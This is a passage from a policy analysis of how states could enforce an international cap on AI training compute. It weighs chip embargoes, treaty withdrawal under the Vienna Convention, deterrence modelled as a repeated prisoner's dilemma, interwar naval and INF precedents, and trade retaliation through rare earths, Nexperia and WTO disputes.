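A supplier state with its own chip plants might keep adding to its stock of chips during an embargo. How long it could do so is much less certain than how long chips last, because no plant that uses EUV machines has yet lost access to all foreign parts and servicing.

Chemicals would probably run short first. Plants hold weeks or months of supplies, and photoresists spoil within months, so a government could not stockpile years' worth. EUV machines would be the next problem, because parts of their light sources wear out within months and ASML's engineers do much of the maintenance. ASML can reportedly also disable the machines remotely. A plausible guess is that an advanced plant would keep most of its output for a few months and lose much of it within a year or so.

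Older machines can run for longer without their makers' support. In October 2022, after new American export controls, the American equipment makers Lam Research and KLA stopped supporting their machines at Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of flash memory. The company kept producing and later brought out new generations of memory. But it does not use EUV machines, and it could turn to Chinese equipment makers for some of what it lost.

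If Taiwan kept its chips, a few months of production would be enough to matter. An advanced wafer spends about three months in the plant, so TSMC always has many unfinished wafers. TSMC also makes Google's own AI processors, which Broadcom supplies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. If Taiwan kept three months' worth, it would have nearly twice the computing power of Colossus 2, provided it also had the memory, servers and electricity to run them.

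### Three kinds of violator

An importer with 1,000 H100-equivalents could still break the MIRI draft's limit in about a month, so an embargo would come too late to stop a first violation. But the embargo would put much larger runs out of reach, because a run of 10^26 FLOP would take the importer eight years and many of its chips would fail before the run ended.

The United States could break either limit within days at a single site. Even if every other supplier state stopped deliveries on the day the run started, the United States would still have everything it needed for the run.

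The Netherlands controls a more complete chokepoint than the United States does, but it would be in much the same position as the importer. If it could gather 10,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take three days and a run of 10^26 almost ten months, and an embargo would stop it from buying more chips to speed up the longer run.

A state with a chokepoint can threaten to retaliate, which may deter the other parties from imposing an embargo. A large stock lets a state finish its run even if they impose one. The United States has both, while the Netherlands has only the chokepoint.

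Some countries have a stock of imported advanced chips but could not make their own. Malaysia controls none of the main steps in making them, yet the site at Nusajaya could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in an hour and a half. Epoch AI expected a data centre for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates to have about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026. Either government would have to take over a private site to use it, but an embargo would then take nearly as long to affect that country as it would the United States. Chip denial is therefore weak against any country that has been allowed to import enough chips, as well as against supplier states.

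### Whether slower growth is punishment enough

Supporters of chip denial can reply that a single training run gives a state little lasting advantage. AI companies train one model after another, usually with more computing power each time, so a state without new chips would eventually fall behind.

China's experience partly supports this. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* found that TSMC had made the processors in the vast majority of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and that Huawei also relied on memory from Samsung. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its entire Chinese supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output, according to Epoch AI.

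The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States sold China 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Withholding chips can therefore hold a country back for years. But China started with a small stock of chips, and it has kept training advanced models despite the restrictions.

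A country with a large stock of chips would also fall behind, possibly before its chips wore out. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, the United States started with 72% of it, and every new chip went to other countries, those countries together would catch up with the United States in about five months.

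That figure is the best case for an embargo, and it depends on two unlikely conditions. The other suppliers would have to keep production growing without American chip designs, software and machine parts. They would also have to use the new chips while a treaty restricted their training. If they obeyed the cap and the United States did not, a larger share of the world's chips would not give them better models.

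How much the loss of growth in the chip stock matters also depends on what the treaty caps. If it caps each training run, the loss would matter very little for the United States. Using all 12 million of its H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, the country could complete a run of 10^29 FLOP in about eight months. That is 100,000 times the MIRI draft's limit, and the lack of new chips would become a serious obstacle only for runs around that size. Smaller violations would need only part of the stock. American developers could also take over more of it than they use now, since Epoch AI notes that the leading AI companies leave much of the world's AI computing power to other users.

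Better methods would also get more out of the existing chips. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. If American researchers kept up that pace, the gain would far outweigh a loss of 10% of the chips, and a country with no new chips could keep training more capable models for several years.

An embargo suits a cap on a country's total computing power much better. If a country is adding chips beyond its national limit, an embargo stops the excess from growing once the last shipments arrive and local plants run down. It does not remove the existing excess. If a treaty required the United States to halve its stock of chips and it refused, ordinary failures would take more than six years to halve it.

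## Reciprocal withdrawal as a response to violation

Reciprocal withdrawal means responding to another party's violation by suspending or leaving one's own obligations. Under a compute cap, the other parties can drop their own limits and train models as large as the violator's. A chip embargo depends on what they can withhold, but reciprocal withdrawal uses chips they already own, so it requires no control over the supply chain and can begin the day the violation is discovered. Arms control between great powers has mostly relied on it, since nobody can fine or imprison a great power.

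The threat deters only a government that would rather live under the cap than in a race.

### What treaty law allows

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers what parties may do after a "material breach", which it defines as repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. Under the MIRI draft, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would clearly qualify, but a late update to the chip register probably would not.

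When one party violates a treaty with many parties, the others may unanimously agree to suspend or end it, either for the violator alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party may suspend its own obligations entirely if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the standard example, because each state disarms on condition that the others do, and a compute cap would work the same way. China could therefore suspend its limits after an American violation without anyone's agreement, though it could not end the treaty alone.

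The procedure is slow compared with a violation that may take only days. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party that wants to withdraw must notify the others and normally wait at least three months. If any party objects, they must first seek a peaceful settlement. The waiting period has an exception for "special urgency", which China would surely invoke. A party that learns of a breach and acquiesces in it can lose the right to respond. The United States never ratified the convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law.

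Under the law of state responsibility, an injured state may also take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a violator stop or repair the harm. Article 22 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) excuses such acts towards the violator. According to the commentary by the International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafted the articles, the injured state must first demand compliance and offer to negotiate. Its response must be proportionate, temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, and it may not use force. A state that is wrong about the violation is itself responsible for breaking the law.

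Countermeasures are poorly suited to a compute cap because they excuse a breach only towards the violator, and China would owe its restraint to every party. If it trained a forbidden model in response to a US violation, it would still be breaking its promise to Kenya and Brazil. Suspension under Article 60 avoids this problem. An injured state could make better use of countermeasures by breaking some other obligation to the violator, such as a trade commitment. The commission allows this partly because an injured state may be unable to respond in kind.

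The third legal route is to withdraw, which many arms control treaties allow if a party decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party judges this for itself and need not prove that anyone broke the treaty. It usually has to give a few months' notice.

### When the threat of a race deters cheating

Game theorists model this kind of bargain as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two parties decide each year whether to keep the cap. A party receives R if both keep it, P if both race, and T if it cheats while the other complies. Cheating yields the most in the short run, and mutual restraint is better than a race, so T > R > P.

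If one party cheats, the other detects it with probability q each year. Once that happens, both race from then on. The discount factor, d, is the value a party places on a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff now. If d is 0.9, ten points next year are worth nine today.

Keeping the cap forever is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating until caught is worth V, where:

V = T + d × [(1 − q)V + qP/(1 − d)]

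The cheat collects T now. Next year it is either still undetected, and in the same position as before, or caught and in a permanent race. Restraint holds if R/(1 − d) is at least as large as V, which simplifies to:

d ≥ (T − R) / ((T − R) + q(R − P))

T − R is the yearly gain from cheating, and R − P is the yearly loss after restraint collapses. The table uses invented payoffs of T = 10 and R = 6.

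| Payoff from a race (P) | Chance of detection per year (q) | Lowest discount factor at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

The discount factor must reflect both how much a government values future security and the chance that the arrangement ends for other reasons, such as a change of government. Few governments would value next year's security at barely half of this year's, so a factor of 0.57 would be easy to reach if only the first mattered. But suppose a government's ordinary discount factor is 0.95, and it sees a 30% chance each year that the treaty will collapse anyway. Its effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, which is enough in the first row of the table but in none of the others.

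Better inspection would raise q. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors with access to both hardware and staff could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. But even if detection were certain, the required discount factor would be 0.80 for a leader who expects to win a race and so values it at 5. If that leader values a race at 6, the same as the cap, the required factor is 1, and no realistic degree of patience is enough.

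### If one violation gives a decisive lead

The model assumes that punishment comes soon enough to hurt the violator. This assumption fails if a single violation puts the violator so far ahead that no other state can catch up. Its payoff in later years would then be closer to T than to P, so the threat of a race would do little to deter it.

Whether AI works this way is in dispute. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the American research firm Rhodium Group on December 2, 2026, describes two camps that disagree about what will happen once AI models can build their successors without human help. Anthropic and many supporters of strict export controls argue that the United States has a limited time to use its lead in computing power. Others, including Nvidia's former head Jensen Huang, see such models as another normal step in AI development.

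One run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would hardly be decisive, since many existing models have already passed that level. A violator would probably need far larger runs, or a long series of them, which would give the others more chances to notice. But the largest data centres can finish a run a hundred times that size in days, and better training methods keep increasing what a given amount of compute can achieve. The threat of a race therefore works better against gradual cheating than against a sudden attempt to build a much more powerful system, which is the violation that supporters of a cap fear most.

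### Whose withdrawal would matter

A threat to resume training deters a violator only as much as the training itself would worry it. If the United States violated the cap, China is the only other state whose resumed training would worry it much, although China has only about a seventh as much AI computing power.

Whether China could become a stronger rival depends increasingly on how many chips it can make itself. Rhodium Group projected the gap between the computing power installed in the United States and all the computing power available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In the first, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the second, it strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

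| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows strongly | Gap in 2030 if it grows weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | 7 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 5 times | 17 times |

The rental scenario overstates China's strength in a dispute over the cap, because Washington could end the rentals as soon as the dispute began. Only chips under Chinese control would support a Chinese threat. The strict enforcement scenario is therefore a better guide, and in it China's own production accounts for the whole difference between a gap of 5 and a gap of 17. These are projections, and Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

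If China left the treaty, it could be a more serious competitor than its share of the world's chips suggests. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that DeepSeek released a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. But American developers can copy published methods, and would apply them to many more chips.

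American export controls thus widen the gap, which raises the payoff that Washington can expect from a race and weakens China's threat to start one. In the model, they move the United States from P = 3 towards P = 5. Yet the same controls may make Washington more willing to accept a cap in the first place. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic argues that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if China slows down too.

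A state with no frontier AI puts no pressure on a violator by withdrawing. If Kenya suspended its obligations after an American violation, for example, American developers would face no new competitor. The Netherlands is in a similar position despite ASML, because it has few AI chips of its own. Taiwan and South Korea could do more harm by withholding the chips and memory they make than by starting to train models. Chatham House similarly argues that because American and Chinese companies own most AI infrastructure, controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them.

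The threat is much stronger when the United States makes it. If China broke the cap, the United States could respond with about seven times as much computing power.

### The danger to the punisher and to bystanders

In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the victim of cheating has a selfish reason to retaliate. If a party receives 2 points a year for keeping the cap while its rival cheats, and 3 for racing too, then racing punishes the rival and also leaves the party better off. Its threat to race is therefore believable.

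Withdrawing from an AI cap may not be a credible punishment, because a second racer would add to the danger the cap is meant to prevent. If the extra risk lowers the punisher's payoff from racing by 2 points, to 1, it does better to keep to the cap even though the other side has broken it. A violator who knows this can expect no retaliation. Nuclear deterrence has a similar weakness, because a government may threaten a response it would not want to carry out.

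Countries without an AI industry would be worse off still. They would gain nothing from the race and could not influence it, but an uncontrolled system could harm their people just as much. If China answered an American training run with one of its own, these countries would face two dangerous projects instead of one. The response would also be hard to reverse. China could delete the new model, but its researchers would keep what they had learned, and copies might already have spread.

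Scher and colleagues describe a race to superintelligence as "lose-lose" and call the incentive to cheat illusory. A government that agreed with them would have little reason to cheat and would mainly need assurance that its rivals were not cheating either. A government that doubted the danger, or thought its own scientists could manage it, would be tempted to cheat and might value a race almost as highly as the cap. Reciprocal withdrawal works best on a government between these positions, one that does not fear a race enough to refrain from cheating but fears it enough to want the cap to survive.

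The other parties have options between full restraint and an unlimited race. They could first expand their data centres and prepare code and data without starting a forbidden run. They could also raise the limit by a fixed amount and offer to lower it again if the violator stopped. These steps would put less pressure on the violator than an unlimited race, but they would be safer, so a threat to take them would be easier to believe.

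### The naval treaties between the world wars

The interwar naval treaties are a good historical test because the main naval powers built their own warships. Nobody could punish the United States, Britain or Japan by refusing to sell them battleships, so the treaties depended heavily on the fear of a building race.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the battleship tonnage of Britain, the United States and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 added limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept them. Britain did not want to be bound while its neighbours built freely, so the treaty included a provision later called the escalator clause. It let a party exceed its limits if new construction by a state not bound by them materially affected that party's security. The party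 had to tell the others how much tonnage it would add and why, and they could then increase theirs proportionately.

In 1936, Britain used the escalator clause of the 1930 London Naval Treaty to keep some old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The treaty survived the increase in limits. The clause dealt with states outside the treaty, but a compute treaty could respond to violations in the same way, by letting the other parties raise their training limits in steps.

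Several navies cheated on tonnage. The treaties had no inspectors, so each government reported the displacement of its own ships. Italy's Zara-class heavy cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. Japan announced that its Mogami-class cruisers would displace 8,500 tons, but they displaced well over 10,000. In 1936 British officials got a close look at one of the Italian cruisers, the Gorizia, when it came to Gibraltar for repairs, and concluded that it was overweight. Britain did not leave the treaties over it. A somewhat heavier cruiser did not justify a building race, and a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP probably would not either.

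Japan's exit is a harder case for the theory. The Japanese officers who supported the treaties argued that the limits protected Japan, because American shipyards could build far more than Japanese ones. Their opponents considered the inferior ratio itself the danger and believed that Japan could compete without limits. In the model's terms, the two groups disagreed about P. The opponents won, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would end the Washington treaty. It walked out of a new naval conference in January 1936, and both treaties' tonnage limits lapsed at the end of that year.

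Japanese designers used the notice period to work on a new battleship. In November 1937 a shipyard in Kure began building the Yamato, which displaced about 64,000 tons, almost twice the old limit of 35,000. Britain, France and the United States had signed a treaty with an escalator clause of its own. When Japan refused to disclose its plans in 1938, they raised their battleship limit to 45,000 tons. They did not know how large the Yamato was, so they set the new limit far below its size.

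The building race that Japanese supporters of the treaties had feared did follow. In 1940 the US Congress authorised a naval expansion of about 70%, and American yards then outbuilt Japan's by a wide margin. The threat of this race had not kept Japan in the treaties, even though Japan was much the weaker industrial power. A supplier state with a large lead in AI would have even less reason to be deterred, and its rivals would have far less time to respond than the four years the Yamato took to build.

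### The end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows what happens when a party does withdraw over a violation. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspectors from each side checked that the other had destroyed its missiles.

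In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied it, and years of talks did not resolve the dispute. In December 2018 the United States declared a material breach. The following February it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's supreme interests clause. Russia suspended its own obligations in return. The treaty ended on August 2, 2019, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have banned.

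The US withdrawal failed as punishment because it did not make Russia give up the missile, and it freed Russia from the rest of the treaty as well. Scher and colleagues note that Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by the limits. But American officials wanted more than to punish Russia. They also wanted missiles to match China's, which the treaty had never covered, so leaving was partly an opportunity for them. The case is therefore weaker evidence about whether a government that valued the treaty more could have used the threat of withdrawal to save it.

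The withdrawal also harmed other countries. The Russian missile could reach most of Europe but not the American mainland. European governments had benefited from the ban, but they were not parties to it and had no vote on ending it. Most of the world would be in the same position under a compute cap.

### Leaving under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft also has a supreme interests clause, which lets a state withdraw with 12 months' notice. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also requires a year, and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days. During the 12 months, the departing state must remove every covered chip cluster and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory to places that the treaty's Executive Council approves, or make the hardware permanently unusable. The treaty's technical body and the council's members supervise this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond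 the exit terms they readily found in earlier treaties. They want strong barriers to withdrawal because one country's departure could lead others to follow it into a race.

These terms would make withdrawal almost useless as a response to cheating. If the United States broke the cap and China left in protest, China would have to surrender the chips it needed to compete. It would do better to stay in the treaty, keep its hardware and suspend its limits under Article 60. The draft also lets a party take "protective actions", including military strikes, on credible evidence of a serious violation. The party doesn't have to wait for the council, which reviews the actions afterwards. In effect, the draft replaces the threat to race with a threat of force, which is safer for bystanders if nobody has to carry it out.

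The clause is worded the same for every state, but it would harm some much more than others. A departing importer would lose its data centres. The United States would lose the world's largest stock of AI chips and its advanced chip plants. Taiwan would have to empty or disable the factories that make most of the world's AI chips. The remaining members might not want that, since they would lose their supply of chips.

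An importer would have little choice but to comply if the United States and China both insisted. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would be in a similar position because they depend on American technology, trade and protection. No country has comparable power over the United States. If it withdrew, it would still sit on the council during its year of notice, and because the council decides by consensus, it could block approval of any place to send its chips. China could respond by resuming training or imposing sanctions. It could also attack American data centres, but that would risk a nuclear war. The United States would face the same risk if it attacked Chinese data centres after China withdrew.

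Scher and colleagues recognise the difficulty, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite United Nations sanctions. They suggest that worried parties could agree in advance on switches for shutting down each other's chips, licences that several states must renew, or placing important data centres in third countries. Unlike the exit clause, these measures would not depend on a departing state to dismantle its own industry.

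Without them, even the notice period would favour a large supplier state. The existing American stock of chips could complete a run as large as 10^29 FLOP in about eight months, well before the deadline for handing the chips over.

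## Trade retaliation through goods other than chips

A state with a large stock of chips can finish a forbidden training run whatever its suppliers do, but the chips don't protect it from a magnet shortage or the loss of export customers. A government with no control over the chip supply can therefore still punish a chip-making state through other trade.

Suppose a government gains G from breaking the cap and would lose L if another state retaliated. If it puts the probability of retaliation at p, the threat deters it when:

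p × L > G

The harm L depends on how heavily the target relies on the good and how long it needs to find a substitute. The probability p depends on how much retaliation would hurt the punisher, through both lost trade and the target's response. As an invented example, a threat to cause 300 points of harm does not deter a government that expects to gain 100 and sees a one in five chance of retaliation, because the expected harm is only 0.2 × 300 = 60.

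### China's rare earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), and makes a similar share of the magnets.

On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on almost every country, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. The list included dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. Officials issued licences slowly, and in May China exported about three-quarters fewer magnets than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that month, and Suzuki stopped making one of its models in Japan.

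The United States first retaliated by restricting sales of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane to China. After talks in London in June, it lifted those restrictions and China sped up the licences. In July, Washington also reversed its April decision to stop Nvidia from selling the H20, a weakened AI chip, to China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets.

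On October 9, China added five more rare earths to the list and claimed authority over foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, much as the Foreign Direct Product Rule does for American technology. Chinese officials would also decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. The two presidents agreed to a truce in South Korea on October 30. China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States halved a 20% tariff and suspended a new rule that extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

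Analysts disagree about how much of this Washington conceded because of rare earths. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a discussion among China specialists in autumn 2025, thought the magnet cut-off had convinced the Trump administration that Beijing had all the leverage. The contributor considered that belief false but listed its consequences, including the H20 sales and a delay to a $400 million arms package for Taiwan. In December Trump also allowed sales of Nvidia's stronger H200. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (Burnham 2025) attributes that decision to fear of a trade disruption. The administration may also have wanted the money. According to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman 2026), it demanded 20% of the revenue from an earlier round of chip sales to China and settled for 15%.

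The truce still holds, but only through short-term suspensions of China's export controls. On November 9, 2026, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months, to January 10 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The April licensing rules remain in force. China has also suspended until January 27 its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons, but its ban on sales to military users remains (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

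For about a year the threat seems to have restrained American policy. In January 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that the administration was avoiding new technology restrictions that might upset the truce. Alan Estevez, who ran American export controls under President Biden, expected no significant changes that year because of the deal between Trump and Xi, according to Covington's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race With Relaxed US Controls* (2026).

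Days before the Shenzhen meeting in November, the Commerce Department issued what Rhodium Group calls the biggest technology control of Trump's second term. The rule stops Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres and requires licences for sales to five countries with a high risk of smuggling. On November 24, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, although it could have restored the ban in response.

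### Who could do more damage

*Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the West lost the power to change Chinese policy years ago and that China now holds the leverage through minerals. Chris McGuire, a former White House official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, thinks the United States has escalation dominance, meaning it could do more harm at each further step of a trade war. The United States can withhold chips and software, and the dollar made up about 58% of the world's disclosed foreign currency reserves at the end of 2024, according to ChinaFile. Neither side used its strongest measures in 2025, so nobody knows which would have given in first.

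The United States' position should improve with time as it develops other sources of rare earths. In 2010 Japanese companies reported that China had halted their rare earth shipments during a dispute over a fishing boat. Japan then invested in an Australian producer, and over the next decade or so it cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%. In July 2025 the US Defense Department bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. The company's large new magnet plant should open in 2028. Supplies of dysprosium and terbium will take longer to replace, because few mines outside China and Myanmar produce much of either.

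China also asked for much less in 2025 than compliance with a compute cap. It wanted Washington to suspend tariffs and rules that were mostly a few months old. An American government that hoped for a decisive lead in AI would weigh the loss of magnets against a far larger gain. Magnet shortages came much faster than a chip embargo would take effect, but car plants still took several weeks to run out of magnets, and the largest data centres could finish the forbidden run in days.

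### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes cheap, simple chips that nearly every car contains. Most of the chips from its European plants go to Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block major decisions at Nexperia because it feared that the company's Chinese owner, Wingtech, was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. On October 4, China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Honda soon had to stop production in Mexico, and Volkswagen warned of shortages. China began to exempt civilian shipments in early November, after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government suspended its order on November 19.

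The order lasted seven weeks, but Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia, because the court's restrictions stayed in force. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had also stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, and its revenue fell 94% (Global Times, *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*, 2026). In September it reported that a Dongguan court had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026).

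In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and others for $2 billion, alleging that they had built a separate supply chain in China (Global Times, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026). The Amsterdam court then ordered Wingtech to drop some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to 300 million euros (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). By mid-November Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70% that year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

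China thus made a supplier state back down without restricting AI chips or lithography. The pressure swayed the minister, who could drop the order, but not the judges. Failing to sway judges might matter less in a dispute over a compute cap, since the government could usually stop the training run itself. Directing the harm at the target state would be harder. In the Dutch case, most of the damage fell on foreign carmakers because the Netherlands makes few cars, and the Chinese owner that Beijing was defending suffered badly.

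### Antigua against the United States

A small state can retaliate lawfully and still achieve almost nothing. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of under 100,000 people, had an online gambling industry that mostly served Americans, though US law banned it from taking their bets. In 2003 Antigua complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the ban broke a US promise to open its market to such services.

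The WTO's Appellate Body largely sided with Antigua in 2005. It accepted that a government may ban online gambling to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it treated foreign and domestic companies alike. One US law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

The United States did not change its laws to comply, so Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year, less than the American economy produced in a minute at the time. Tariffs would mainly have made imports more expensive for Antiguans, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights, patents and trademarks instead. Antigua received final authorisation in January 2013 and discussed opening a website to sell American films and music without paying their owners, but never did.

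The United States moved to withdraw gambling from its WTO commitments. It offered the European Union and other large members better access to other service markets in return, but did not reach a settlement with Antigua.

Brazil did better in a case over American cotton subsidies, winning the right to much larger retaliation, including against intellectual property. Just before Brazil was due to begin in 2010, the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farmers, and it paid another $300 million in 2014 to end the dispute. Most of the subsidies continued in the meantime.

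WTO retaliation would be a poor way to enforce a compute cap, even for a large state, because its value is limited to the trade that the complainant has lost. If an American company trained a forbidden model, Kenya would face more danger but lose no exports, so it would be allowed no retaliation. The WTO's appeal system has also broken down because the United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body. A group of 26 members, counting the EU as one, uses a substitute (Policy Center for the New South), but the United States is not among them. The United States can therefore stop a ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body that has no judges.

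### Whether the power to retaliate predicts compliance

In *On the Economic Success of GATT/WTO Dispute Settlement* (2004), the economist Chad Bown studied trade disputes from 1973 to 1998. He found that governments opened their markets more when the complainant bought a larger share of their exports and so could do more damage by retaliating. The Antigua and Brazil cases fit this pattern. But Bown's data cover only disputes that reached the formal system, so they would miss any government that settled earlier, or never broke the rule, because its trading partner was powerful.

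A country's share of American exports would by itself be a poor guide to whether it could punish the United States. In 2024 the EU bought about 18% of American goods exports, Canada 17%, Mexico 16% and China only 7%. Yet China won more concessions from Washington in 2025 than any of the others, because it could withhold goods that American factories needed.

Political demands are harder to enforce than trade rules. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged sanctions at least partly successful in about a third of 204 cases, and in about half of those with modest aims. Making a state give up a strategic technology is a more ambitious aim. The political scientist Robert Pape thought an earlier edition had greatly overcounted successes, often by crediting sanctions with results that military force had achieved.

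### Goldstein and Salib's proposal

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib then considered how to bring China into such a slowdown. They argue that Beijing will reject any agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and they want Washington to be ready to threaten China with throttling to encourage a mutual deal. They had already called for collaboration instead of a race in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025).

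Like any threat in a negotiation, the threat of trade retaliation works by making refusal worse for China. If refusing means open competition with a good supply of American chips, China may prefer to refuse, but if it means much tighter limits on chips and other trade, a deal on fair terms looks better. Washington must also promise not to impose those limits if China agrees, because otherwise China gains nothing by agreeing.

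That promise is hard to believe at the moment. Washington has just restricted overseas rentals without asking for a slowdown in return, and the MATCH Act would add limits on chipmaking machines. Washington could still offer to lift these measures, but Congress would have to cooperate. Chinese experts quoted in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) already see American calls for a slowdown as a way of containing China.

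Others would keep trade pressure out of AI diplomacy. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want talks to cover only shared technical dangers and to exclude export controls. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, also argues that governments should not bargain with existential risks. This advice is sensible for a first exchange between officials who distrust each other, but with a binding cap, each side would want to know what would happen if the other broke it.

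### The same threat against the United States

China could copy the method by threatening to withhold rare earths unless the United States joined a cap and kept to it. Its restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 make the threat believable, and Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep limiting American controls. Each side would then have leverage over the other, China through minerals and the United States through chips and software.

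China would have to accept limits on its own AI too, or Washington would see the demand for a cap as an attempt to overtake it. The threat of trade retaliation would work better for keeping the United States in a treaty than for getting it to sign one, because a president who had already accepted the cap would have less to gain by cheating than one who still hoped to win the race.

### Sanctions by middle powers

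*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that countries without leading AI companies could start without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. If a superpower crossed agreed red lines in AI research, members would escalate to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

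All members would impose each penalty together, so that no member would face a superpower's retaliation alone. Each new member would make staying outside more expensive, until the superpowers had reason to join.

The threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. The EU and India together have about 21% of world output at market exchange rates and 23% of the world's population. Without India, the threshold is difficult to meet. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico together have far more than enough output but only about 17% of the population.

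Such a group could hurt the United States, since Europe alone is a huge market for American services. Services trade between the EU and the United States reached 746 billion euros in 2023, and the EU bought 109 billion euros more than it sold, according to *From Cooperation to Anomie and Transaction in the Transatlantic Relationship*. If Washington then threatened the EU, the EU could use its Anti-Coercion Instrument. But European companies depend on American cloud computing and software, so a broad embargo would hurt them immediately.

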